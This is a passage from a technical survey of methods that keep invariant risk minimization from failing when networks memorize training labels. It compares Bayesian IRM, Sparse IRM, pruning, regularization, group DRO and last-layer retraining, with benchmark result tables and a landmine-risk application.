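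The penalty is also equally high for a network that memorizes exceptions to colour and one that memorizes exceptions to shape, provided their training margins are equal. The preference for shape has to come from comparing networks that have not memorized their training data, for which the penalty still contains information about the environments.

With squared error, fixed noise does not keep the penalty from vanishing. The derivative of a squared error is linear in w, so positive and negative noise cancel, and the average gradient equals the gradient at w = 1. Both memorizers in the four-example problem would still have zero penalty. The noise does add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the outputs, but this term is the same for both memorizers because they give the same outputs on the training data.

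Yet Bayesian IRM also helped in Lin and colleagues' regression task, where the linear model has only four inputs.

| Training examples | IRMv1 error | Bayesian IRM error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.15 | 1.82 |
| 2,000 | 4.31 | 2.90 |
| 1,000 | 8.76 | 3.17 |
| 500 | 13.75 | 3.86 |

This model is too small to memorize the data, so preventing memorization cannot explain the improvement. Sampling error may have been reduced by both the prior, which pulls the classifier towards zero, and the extra penalty on large outputs. Some of the gain on small image datasets could also come from reduced sampling error.

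### Later tests of Bayesian IRM

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) cites Lin and colleagues' finding that IRM's performance depends on model size, and adds that it also depends on the difficulty of the environments and the type of dataset. A remedy for memorization addresses only the effect of model size, so its value on other datasets has to be measured separately.

Yoshida and Naganuma compared Bayesian IRM with ERM and four other IRM methods on three datasets. The environments are different rotations of handwritten digits in Rotated MNIST, artistic styles in PACS, and photograph collections in VLCS. In new environments, they measured accuracy and expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

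| Dataset | ERM accuracy | Bayesian IRM accuracy | ERM calibration error | Bayesian IRM calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 88.3% | 87.6% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| PACS | 73.8% | 67.2% | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| VLCS | 70.0% | 70.2% | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| Average | 77.4% | 75.0% | 10.2 | 11.0 |

Bayesian IRM had the lowest average accuracy of the six methods, mostly because of PACS. Its calibration was better than ERM's on two datasets and much worse on the third. A variant of IRM that also penalizes the variance of the features was the most consistently calibrated, with an average calibration error of 7.5. But on Colored MNIST, Bayesian IRM was among the methods with similar calibration error in the training and test environments, which is closer to what invariance requires.

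The accuracy comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Yoshida and Naganuma stopped training once a network reached a set validation accuracy, so that they could compare calibration between methods with similar accuracy. Stopping early also limits memorization, which reduces the problem that Bayesian IRM addresses. The datasets are also part of DomainBed, where a working penalty probably has little to remove outside Colored MNIST.

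Their noise settings matter even more. They drew five noisy classifiers at a time, with standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Even at 0.2, the chance that the classifier turns negative is about 3 in 10 million, so the effect behind the −0.16t gradient practically disappears. If the derivation above is right, these experiments tested a method very close to IRMv1.

Using ResNet-18, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) found that Bayesian IRM had a small advantage over IRMv1 on two colored image datasets. On Colored MNIST with 50,000 images, Bayesian IRM scored 66.5% and IRMv1 64.7%. On a version with colored pictures of clothing, they scored 75.5% and 74.3%. ERM scored about 30% on both datasets. On PACS and VLCS, however, Bayesian IRM scored slightly below ERM, with 76.3% against 76.7% on PACS and 56.7% against 57.7% on VLCS.

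The 1.8-point lead on Colored MNIST is close to the 2.5-point lead that Lin and colleagues found with the same number of images. Neither result contradicts the large gains at 5,000 and 10,000 images, but no separate group has yet tested those gains in a comparable way.

Yoshida and Slavakis also modified the penalty inside Bayesian IRM. They squared each example's gradient before averaging, so that the gradients could not cancel each other, and added the variance of the result across environments. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 69.0% on Colored MNIST, and from 68.8% to 69.5% on average over all four datasets. So averaging over classifiers had left some of the information in the environments unused, even on Colored MNIST, where it worked best.

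### Two related methods with different aims

*A Bit More Bayesian* (Xiao, Shen and colleagues, 2021) had already combined Bayesian inference with learning from several environments. Its method, domain-invariant learning with uncertainty, treats both the features and the classifier as uncertain in a two-layer Bayesian network. Uncertain feature weights could also disrupt a feature extractor that has memorized labels, whereas the uncertainty in Bayesian IRM does not affect the extractor.

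According to Lin and colleagues, the method trains the network to give matching outputs for examples that have the same label but come from different environments. They object that this fails when labels are noisy. In Colored MNIST, two images with the same label show the same class of digit only if both labels are intact or both are flipped, which happens 62.5% of the time. The other 37.5% of pairs train the network to give matching outputs for different classes.

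In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, their method scored 50.22% on Colored MNIST with 50,000 images and 43.83% with 5,000. The second score is well above IRMv1's but below chance. The method scored 56.2% on ColoredObject and 50.2% on CifarMnist. These tests have deliberately noisy labels, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs on clean labels.

Bayesian Invariant Prediction, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, infers which set of features is invariant. With three measurements per patient, for example, there are eight possible sets, and the posterior gives the probability of each one given the data from all the hospitals. Bayesian IRM instead places its distribution over classifier weights and uses an ordinary network to choose the features.

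Inferring a set of features requires a list of candidates, such as age and blood pressure. A photograph has no entry for the animal's shape, so a network has to construct that feature from the pixels, and it can memorize its training images while doing so.

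## Limiting the network's size as a sparsity remedy

Bayesian IRM leaves the feature extractor as large as before, so the extractor can still store the training labels. Sparsity methods limit the extractor by multiplying each weight by a mask entry of 0 or 1 and capping the number of 1s. Under a tight enough cap, a network should fit best by using its weights for features that many examples share, because a weight that responds to the shape of a digit helps with thousands of examples, while weights that memorize a wrong label help with only one. The invariance penalty can then stay positive for features whose relation to the label differs between environments.

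### Pruning a trained network

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, asked whether a network that relies on a spurious feature still contains a smaller network that doesn't. They trained a network with ERM on Full Colored MNIST, then used data from the test distribution to search for a mask. The resulting subnetwork did better on that distribution than the full network. They call the idea that such subnetworks exist the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, after an earlier hypothesis that large networks contain small ones that train well on their own.

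This experiment shows that a biased network contains useful structure, but finding it required test data. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) object to searching with such data in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning*. They also object that the search prunes for performance on the whole dataset rather than targeting spurious features.

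Zhang and colleagues' practical method, modular risk minimization (MRM), has three steps.

1. Train the full network.
2. Search for a sparse mask that gives a low loss, with an invariance penalty if desired.
3. Return the remaining weights to their original starting values and retrain them.

Only the oracle, a comparison version, uses information about the test environment in step 2. Zhang and colleagues report that MRM improved accuracy in new environments on several tasks and could be combined with other methods, including IRM and REx. In their motivating example, a linear problem with many spurious features, a sparse classifier does about as well as an ordinary one on the training distribution and better in new environments.

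They present the method for problems where the invariant features fully determine the label. With noisy labels, a dense network can memorize the exceptions in step 1, so the search in step 2 starts from a network that no longer needs the invariant features. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) found that on highly biased data, the minority examples are important for identifying the unbiased subnetwork. A memorizing network has already fitted those examples without relying on the invariant features.

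### A budget throughout training

Zhou and colleagues proposed Sparse IRM, which limits the number of active weights from the start. Let L be the training loss plus an invariance penalty, either IRMv1's or REx's. Let m be the mask on the extractor's weights and K the budget. Sparse IRM solves

minimize over the weights and m: L(v, m ∘ Φ)

subject to: every mᵢ is 0 or 1, and Σᵢ mᵢ ≤ K

where v is the classifier and m ∘ Φ is the extractor with each weight multiplied by its mask entry. Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones, because a small change to an entry is not allowed. Zhou and colleagues therefore make the mask random. Weight i is active with probability sᵢ, and training adjusts the probabilities:

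minimize over the weights and s: E[L(v, m ∘ Φ)]

subject to: 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ K

The sum of the probabilities is the expected number of active weights. To get a gradient for sᵢ, the method replaces each random 0 or 1 with

σ((log(sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ)

where σ is the logistic function, g₁ and g₀ are random noise and τ is a temperature. This number lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with sᵢ. At a low temperature it is almost exactly 1 with probability sᵢ and almost exactly 0 otherwise.

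A gradient step can push the probabilities over the budget, so the method projects them back to the nearest permitted values. Suppose the budget is 2 and a step gives four weights the values 1.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, which sum to 2. Once the budget is used up, raising one probability lowers the others. At the end of training, one random draw of the mask gives the final network.

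### Why a small budget escapes the linear failure

Dense IRM fails in the linear model of Zhou and colleagues because irrelevant features can fit every label exactly, which takes about as many features as there are examples. With 100 patients from each of two hospitals, 10 invariant measurements and a limit of 10 features, an exact fit must satisfy 200 equations in 10 unknowns. This is almost never possible with noisy labels, so the limit rules out the feature selections that made the penalty vanish.

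Zhou and colleagues state the result as Theorem 1. Let d be the total number of features, and let both environments have n examples. If the budget K equals the number of invariant features and

n > Q₁ + Q₂ · ln(d/δ)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the invariant selection has a strictly lower objective than every other selection within the budget. The constants Q₁ and Q₂ depend on the number of invariant features, the noise and the penalty weight, but not on d.

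The proof deals with two kinds of wrong selection. A selection that includes a spurious feature has a positive penalty, because the theorem assumes that the noise in every spurious feature differs between the environments. A selection that replaces an invariant feature with a random one has a higher loss, because every invariant feature explains at least a minimum amount of the label's variation. In a small sample, either comparison can be reversed by chance. The probability of this happening for any one selection shrinks exponentially with n, and there are at most about dᴷ selections, so n only has to grow with the logarithm of dᴷ, which is K · ln d. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles ln d, from 6.9 to 13.8.

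Du and Banerjee found errors in this proof. It treats some quantities measured on the sample as population quantities, and it relies on an equality that is generally false when a selection leaves out relevant features. In their corrected theorem, the number of examples needed still grows with ln d and polynomially with the number of invariant features, but they obtain this result by limiting the combined strength of the spurious and random features. If every such feature has full strength, as in the original model, their bounds depend directly on the number of features.

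Both theorems describe the best selection but don't give a fast way to find it. Choosing 10 features out of 1,010 means comparing about 3 × 10²³ sets. The random mask makes the search feasible, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

### Accuracy on Colored MNIST and composite images

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on networks of several widths. The table gives test accuracy on Colored MNIST at the largest width, 640.

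| Method | 50,000 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.57% | 24.83% |
| Sparse ERM | 23.51% | – |
| IRMv1 | 60.21% | 36.80% |
| MRM with IRMv1 | 69.32% | 53.58% |
| Sparse IRM with IRMv1 | 73.61% | 68.54% |
| REx | 59.11% | 47.43% |
| MRM with REx | 68.34% | 64.52% |
| Sparse IRM with REx | 71.84% | 70.45% |
| ERM without colour | 74.52% | 71.62% |

With 50,000 images, Sparse IRM's accuracy was within a percentage point of that of the network trained without the spurious colour. Unlike dense IRMv1, it kept improving with width, starting from 63.49% at width 64. MRM recovered much of the loss but was less reliable when memorization was easier. With 20,000 images, the accuracy of MRM combined with IRMv1 fell from 66.17% at width 256 to 53.58% at width 640.

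Training accuracy on Full Colored MNIST shows which networks memorized, because without memorization a network can reach at most 80% from the digit and about 85% from colour.

| Method, width 640 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 89.75% | 57.51% |
| MRM with IRMv1 | 90.04% | 55.91% |
| Sparse IRM with IRMv1 | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| MRM with REx | 70.22% | 61.79% |
| Sparse IRM with REx | 77.28% | 72.83% |
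| ERM without colour | 79.67% | 75.72% |

MRM with IRMv1 must have memorized some labels, so pruning after training did not prevent memorization. Sparse IRM's training accuracy stayed below 80% with both penalties. MRM with REx also had low training accuracy, but its test accuracy was much lower than Sparse IRM's, so memorization doesn't explain all of MRM's failures.

The results for ResNet-18 vary more.

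| Method | ColoredObject | CifarMnist |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| Sparse ERM | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRMv1 | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| MRM with IRMv1 | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Bayesian IRM | 78.1% | 59.3% |
| Sparse IRM with IRMv1 | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| Sparse IRM with REx | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 87.9% | 83.7% |

On ColoredObject, Sparse IRM with IRMv1 nearly matched training without the spurious background, while MRM did 14 points worse than leaving the network dense. Zhou and colleagues attribute MRM's result to dense training, which fills the network with spurious and random features, and to MRM's search, which then permanently discards the invariant ones. On CifarMnist, Sparse IRM remained 20 points below training without the spurious digit. As with Bayesian IRM, its lead there may partly reflect a poorly tuned IRMv1 baseline.

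### Recovering colour from the features

Zhou and colleagues also applied their colour probe to MRM and Sparse IRM. The probe is a second network trained to predict colour from the first network's features.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting colour on new images |
|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 89.2% |
| MRM | 83.4% |
| Sparse IRM | 50.0% |

With Sparse IRM's features, the probe did essentially no better than guessing, even on its own training images, where its accuracy was 50.3%. Swapping the colour of a test image also changed Sparse IRM's features far less than those of the other two networks.

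This is stronger evidence than test accuracy. A network can have good test accuracy while its features still encode colour, and retraining the classifier on those features could make its predictions depend on colour again. Retraining only the classifier cannot restore that dependence if the features contain no usable trace of colour.

### Sparsity without the penalty

Sparse ERM uses the same kind of mask and budget but no invariance penalty. On Colored MNIST it scored within about 1.3 points of ordinary ERM at every width, and on the two ResNet-18 tasks it gained 2.8 and 0.6 points. Du and Banerjee got a similar result with their own sparse ERM, which scored 44.82% on images that combine photographs with digits, compared with 44.93% for ordinary ERM.

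The regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which X₁ is a cause of the outcome and X₂ an effect, shows why. Suppose X₁ has the same variance as the noise in the outcome, 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the model may use only one feature. With unlimited data, the total squared error is 30 for X₁ and about 1.9 for X₂. Sparse ERM selects X₂, the spurious feature, because it predicts better in both environments.

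The invariance penalty can reverse this choice, but only with a large weight. In their proof, Zhou and colleagues measure the penalty by how much each environment's loss would fall if that environment had its own coefficient. This penalty is zero for X₁ and about 0.0075 for X₂, so its weight has to exceed about 3,700 before X₁ has the lower objective. The budget keeps the penalty informative by preventing an exact fit, and the penalty separates invariant features from spurious ones.

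### Features that take few weights

Zhou and colleagues argue that a small network has to use invariant features because the spurious and random features are too numerous for it to represent. This assumes that invariant features are few. In Colored MNIST the opposite is closer to the truth, since the spurious feature, colour, is a single property of the image, while the digit's shape depends on many pixels.

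The network receives each image as 392 numbers, a 14-by-14 grid for red and another for green. To detect colour, one hidden unit can add up a few dozen central pixels from the red grid and pass the result to the output, which takes well under a hundred weights, while recognizing digits takes far more. The simplest way to ignore colour also takes extra weights, because a hidden unit needs two equal weights for each pixel it uses, one for red and one for green. A tight limit on the number of weights therefore favours colour, and a limit too low for digit recognition could leave colour as the only informative feature that fits.

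The same problem can arise in the linear model if the budget is smaller than the number of invariant features. A spurious feature that equals the label plus a little noise is attractive to select because it carries the information of all the invariant features but takes up only one place in the budget.

### Half of the weights is still a large network

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm keeps half of the weights, far more than the theorem's tight budget allows. In the linear example with 10 invariant and 1,000 irrelevant measurements, half would be 505 features, more than enough to fit 200 labels exactly. So the theorem alone doesn't explain the experiments.

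Comparing networks by their number of active weights leads to the same conclusion.

| Network | Active weights | IRMv1 penalty, 50,000 images | IRMv1 penalty, 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, width 160 | 88,000 | 68.50% | 62.42% |
| Sparse, width 256 | 83,000 | 71.06% | 66.54% |
| Dense, width 256 | 166,000 | 66.09% | 53.62% |
| Sparse, width 390 | 153,000 | 72.48% | 67.92% |
| Dense, width 390 | 305,000 | 63.24% | 47.28% |
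| Sparse, width 640 | 331,000 | 73.61% | 68.54% |

The sparse network in the last row has slightly more active weights than the dense one above it, yet its accuracy was 10 points higher when trained on 50,000 images and 21 points higher when trained on 20,000. It also had enough weights to memorize the wrong labels. About 12,500 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong, and memorizing each one with 20 weights would take 250,000 of the 331,000 available.

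The random mask may matter more than the size of the final network. The algorithm starts with every probability at 1, and the first projection onto a budget of one half lowers them all to about 0.5, so each weight is unreliable early in training. A correction that depends on a few particular weights fails whenever the mask removes or shrinks them. The loss on a memorized example therefore remains substantial, and the penalty need not vanish. Features that many weights compute together are less sensitive to this noise. Noise in the classifier may have a similar effect in Bayesian IRM.

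This explanation is an inference from the algorithm. Sparse ERM has the same noise and still uses colour, so the noise could help only alongside the penalty. Training a dense network with IRMv1 and random masks, but no learned budget, would separate the noise's effect from the size limit's.

### Choosing the budget

The theorem sets the budget to the number of invariant features, which a researcher seldom knows. Zhou and colleagues report that their results were not sensitive to the budget. Du and Banerjee treated it as a setting to tune for each dataset and found that small changes made little difference. But tuning requires a way to score each budget, and models that use the spurious feature score higher on validation images from the training environments.

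Du and Banerjee kept 88% of the weights in their ResNet-18 experiments, and their own method applies the limit only to the last layer. They use iterative hard thresholding, which takes a gradient step, keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. For a linear model, they prove that this fast procedure comes close to the best invariant predictor, given enough examples and suitable assumptions.

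They also note that the theorem is about selecting features, whereas Sparse IRM removes individual weights inside the network and leaves the last layer dense. A network with half its weights can still compute every feature it had before, and the last layer can still use them all.

### An independent rerun

Du and Banerjee reran Sparse IRM alongside their own method. The first column of results is for ResNet-18 on combined photographs and digits, and the other two are for a network of width 390 on Full Colored MNIST.

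| Method | Combined images, test | Full Colored MNIST, training | Full Colored MNIST, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.93% | 90.00% | 28.32% |
| IRMv1 | 52.86% | 70.77% | 58.88% |
| Sparse IRM | 57.30% | 92.20% | 65.16% |
| Last-layer thresholding | 62.44% | 80.83% | 63.03% |
| ERM without the spurious feature | 77.85% | 73.06% | 71.36% |

In a separate group's tests, Sparse IRM again beat IRMv1, by 4.4 and 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 and 8.3 points in Zhou and colleagues' results. Sparse IRM took 23% longer to train than ERM on the combined images, while last-layer thresholding took 4% longer.

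The training accuracies are harder to reconcile with the idea behind the method, because in this run sparsity improved test accuracy without preventing memorization. Sparse IRM reached 92.20% on its training set, more than any other method in the comparison. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' version of the dataset, the network must have memorized many of them. Dense IRMv1 reached only 70.77%, so it had memorized much less, but it did worse in the test environment.

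Last-layer thresholding supports the same conclusion. ResNet-18 has more than 11 million weights, but only about 5,000 of them are in the last layer when there are ten classes. Removing 12% of the last layer's weights leaves the rest of the network as able to memorize as before, yet it raised test accuracy on the combined images by almost 10 points.

### A compact model for finding landmines

In *RELand*, Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied the idea outside image benchmarks. Their system estimates landmine risk in Colombia for squares of land 500 metres wide, using 70 features such as distance to roads, land use and past explosions. Only 1.6% of the squares in the main study region contained mines. Citing the work on overfitting in IRM, they designed a small model instead of pruning a large one. The model is a reduced form of TabNet, a network for tabular data, and uses a single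 sparse mask that gives many features a weight of exactly zero for the whole dataset.

Nearby past explosions are the spurious feature, because they predict mines well in most places but fail where nobody has recorded an explosion. Dulce Rubio and colleagues divided the training squares into an easy environment, where past explosions agree with the label, and a hard one, where they don't. These environments depend on the labels, unlike environments defined by hospital or camera site.

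They tested each model on one municipality at a time after training it on the others. The last column gives the average number of mine-free squares that a model ranked above a mined one.

| Model | AUC | Mine-free squares ranked too high |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, ERM | 89.3% | 198 |
| Ordinary network, IRM | 94.2% | 107 |
| TabNet | 92.3% | 133 |
| RELand | 92.9% | 132 |

IRM helped the ordinary network, which also did slightly better than RELand, so a compact design was not necessary for IRM to work on this dataset. The compact design's clearer advantage is that people clearing mines can see which features the model uses. Dulce Rubio and colleagues report that the original TabNet worked poorly with IRM and blame its large number of parameters, but TabNet also differs from RELand in structure.

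RELand's developers report on the website AIhub that tests in Colombia led to the discovery of three new landmines, and that they have deployed a version in Afghanistan.

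## Measuring invariance on data the model has not fitted

Bayesian IRM and sparsity change the network so that the penalty on its training data stays informative. A researcher can also try to keep the network from memorizing that data, most easily with ordinary regularization, or measure invariance on examples it has not memorized.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Lin and colleagues combined IRMv1 with different amounts of weight decay and early stopping, using 10,000 Colored MNIST images.

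| Weight decay | Early stopping | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 95.21% | 21.84% |
| 0.001 | No | 86.39% | 35.60% |
| 0.001 | Yes | 84.20% | 41.92% |
| 0.01 | No | 65.29% | 49.78% |
| 0.01 | Yes | 63.61% | 50.69% |
| 0.1 | No | 50.47% | 50.44% |

Regularization more than doubled test accuracy, but its best result was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Bayesian IRM reached 66.40% in the same comparison.

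Training and test accuracy together indicate how much a network relies on colour and how well it recognizes digits. Suppose a network memorizes nothing, follows colour on a share q of the images and uses the digit on the rest. Colour is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing, so training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by 0.75q. With weight decay of 0.01 and early stopping, the gap is about 13 points, so q is about 17%. The network is right on only 59% of the remaining images, compared with 75% for perfect digit recognition. Strong weight decay removed most of the reliance on colour, but also much of the ability to recognize digits.

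With the usual weight decay of 0.001, early stopping did not prevent memorization. The network had 41.92% test accuracy, so it can follow colour on at most about half of the images. Without memorization, that would limit its training accuracy to about 80%, but it reached 84.20%. The tested values of weight decay are ten times apart, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 might work better than any in the table.

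### Regularization with a worst-group objective

Regularization worked much better with a different objective, group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Group DRO minimizes the highest loss of any group. Their groups combine the label with the spurious feature, so water birds on land are one group and water birds on water are another. At zero training loss, group DRO has the same solutions as ERM.

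The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs in which words such as "never" spuriously predict that the sentences contradict each other. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
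| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard regularization, all the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. The strong weight decay was 10,000 times the usual amount on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. On MultiNLI, more weight decay did not help, and only early stopping did.

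Regularization alone made ERM worse on both image datasets. A regularized network cannot fit every group well, and the objective determines which groups it fits poorly. With ERM, which minimizes average loss, these are the smallest groups, and training accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 35.7%. Under group DRO, it stayed at 97.5%.

A network can still overfit small groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to testing in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. It cannot replace regularization, because at zero training loss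 only the added constants remain, and they are the same for every network that fits the data perfectly.

These results don't imply that strong regularization would make IRMv1 work. Sagawa and colleagues' groups include images whose background contradicts the label, and group DRO can directly increase the weight of those images. In Colored MNIST, using colour still lowers the training loss whichever training environment gets more weight. Its labels are also far noisier.

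### Fitting two weights on the second half of the data

Fresh examples soon stop helping if the penalty adjusts the whole network, because they become training data that the network can also memorize. Wald and colleagues propose an algorithm that avoids this by using the fresh examples to adjust only two numbers.

The algorithm applies to the linear model used in the impossibility theorem, where each input contains a core signal μ_c and a spurious signal θμ_s. It has three steps.

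1. Split the examples from each environment in half.
2. On the first half, average yᵢxᵢ within each environment. This gives two classifiers, w₁ and w₂.
3. On the second half, choose v₁ and v₂ so that the classifier v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ agrees with the labels as strongly as possible, provided that its average score on positive examples is the same in both environments.

Step 3 also caps the size of v₁ and v₂ at 1, since larger weights would otherwise always raise the scores.

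With unlimited data, w₁ equals μ_c + θ₁μ_s and w₂ equals μ_c + θ₂μ_s. The combined classifier's average score on positive examples in environment e is then

(v₁ + v₂)·r_c² + θₑ·(v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂)·r_s²

where r_c and r_s are the lengths of the two signals. The first term is the same in both environments. If θ₁ and θ₂ differ, the scores can be equal only when

v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0.

Multiplying the left-hand side by r_s² also gives the combined classifier's spurious weight, so the constraint removes the spurious part and leaves a core weight of (v₁ + v₂)·r_c².

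In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so its correlations with the label are 0.8 and 0.6. The algorithm can satisfy the constraint by subtracting three quarters of the first classifier from the second (v₁ = −0.75 and v₂ = 1), since −0.75 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.

The negative weight lets the algorithm avoid the impossibility theorem. A classifier that separates the training data must give every example a positive coefficient, so spurious contributions with the same sign add up. Here the first environment's examples have negative coefficients, which push them towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. The algorithm achieves invariance by not fitting these examples.

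Subtraction also removes most of the useful signal. In this example, it leaves a quarter of the core weight that averaging the two classifiers would give, with about 1.8 times as much noise. If noise accounts for most of the classifier's length, subtraction needs about 50 times as many examples to match the average's ratio of core signal to noise. The finite-sample guarantee also requires the environments to differ by a minimum amount and the spurious signal to be strong enough for the constraint to detect.

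In their simulations, Wald and colleagues replaced the constraint in step 3 with the REx penalty. The penalty worked when applied to only two weights, in the same high dimensions where it had failed on all of a classifier's weights.

### The fairness penalty on Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues also tested the idea on Waterbirds. They computed random features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained linear classifiers on them, varying the number of features. The fairness condition required equal false negative rates on water and land backgrounds.

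The ordinary approach adds a penalty on the gap between backgrounds to the training loss. This reduced the gap on test images until the classifier had about 1,000 features, after which it fitted every training image and the penalty had no effect. The two-phase version trains a separate classifier on each background, then combines them under the same penalty. In this version, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

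Wald and colleagues used the whole training set in both phases of this experiment, with no held-out data, because they had few examples for estimating the false negative rates. The gain must therefore come from the small second-stage model, which has only two weights and can hardly close the gap on the training set without also closing it elsewhere. Each image also received one score from the classifier for the other background, which had not trained on that image, so half of the scores were in effect held-out predictions.

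A 20% reduction leaves most of the gap. Using separate data in the second phase might reduce it further, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer is also small compared with the rest of it. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network with ERM, then replace its last layer with one fitted to a small dataset in which every group is equally common. Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses no invariance penalty because the spurious feature no longer predicts the label in the balanced data.

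Retraining the last layer can work only if the earlier layers have learned the invariant features. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. An ERM network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

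They also compared fresh examples with reused ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy for last layers fitted to different balanced datasets. The task in CivilComments is to identify toxic online comments.

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training examples, reused | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
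| Training examples, minority groups withheld from the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Held-out examples | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

Using held-out examples gave better results on all four datasets, by 12 points on CivilComments. The amount of data doesn't explain this, because on MultiNLI the rarest group had only 613 held-out examples, compared with 1,521 training examples.

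The third row is the most direct evidence in this literature that it matters whether the network has already fitted the data. The methods in both middle rows fit the last layer to balanced subsets of the same training set, but in the third row the earlier layers had not trained on the minority groups. Withholding these examples raised accuracy by about 8 points on CelebA and CivilComments but made almost no difference on Waterbirds. Once the earlier layers have fitted a minority-group example, their features for it probably already encode its label, so the last layer can classify it without relying more on the invariant features.

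Using held-out data is not enough if its groups are unbalanced. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when the held-out set looks as unbalanced as the training set. They first suspected that the features of training examples collapse to one point per class while those of held-out examples do not, but their measurements didn't support this. When the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining gave no improvement over ERM. Two methods that appeared to work without balanced groups were balancing the groups indirectly, either by equalizing the classes or by giving more weight to examples that the first network got wrong.

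The last layer can also memorize. On Waterbirds it has 2,048 inputs, and Kirichenko and colleagues fitted it to about 500 group-balanced images. They added a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Retraining every layer from scratch on the balanced images gave only 35.6%. An invariance penalty could in principle replace the balancing, and the method would then need environment labels instead of group labels. But the held-out examples would have to outnumber the last layer's inputs, or some other limit would have to prevent the layer from fitting those examples exactly.

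Results outside the standard benchmarks are less encouraging. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Using held-out predictions to change the training loss

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* uses held-out predictions to train the whole network. It targets networks that learn a spurious rule and memorize the exceptions. For a linear model with very weak weight decay and enough data, the paper proves that the classifier follows the core feature on new examples if the training examples have no noise unique to each one, but follows the spurious feature if they do and that feature is large enough. The classifier fits the training set perfectly in both cases.

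A network that relies on a spurious rule and memorizes the exceptions misclassifies those exceptions when they are held out. Memorization-aware training uses these errors to adjust the loss. It first obtains a prediction for each training example from a network that did not train on that example. It then calibrates the predictions by replacing each label's predicted probability with the label's actual frequency among examples that received similar held-out predictions. During training, it adds the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities to the main network's outputs.

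Suppose the background agrees with the label 90% of the time and the held-out network uses only the background. For a cow on sand, its calibrated probabilities are 10% cow and 90% camel, so the main network's output for "cow" must exceed its output for "camel" by log 9, about 2.2, to reach even odds. For a cow on grass, the log-odds start at 2.2 in favor of "cow".

This adjustment stops training from favoring the background. When the main network's own outputs are all zero, its adjusted probability for the correct label is 0.9 on the 90% of examples that fit the rule and 0.1 on the exceptions. The first group pushes the weight on the background up by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the exceptions push it down by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the two effects cancel. The animal's shape agrees with the label in both groups, so both push the weight on shape up, by a total of 0.18.

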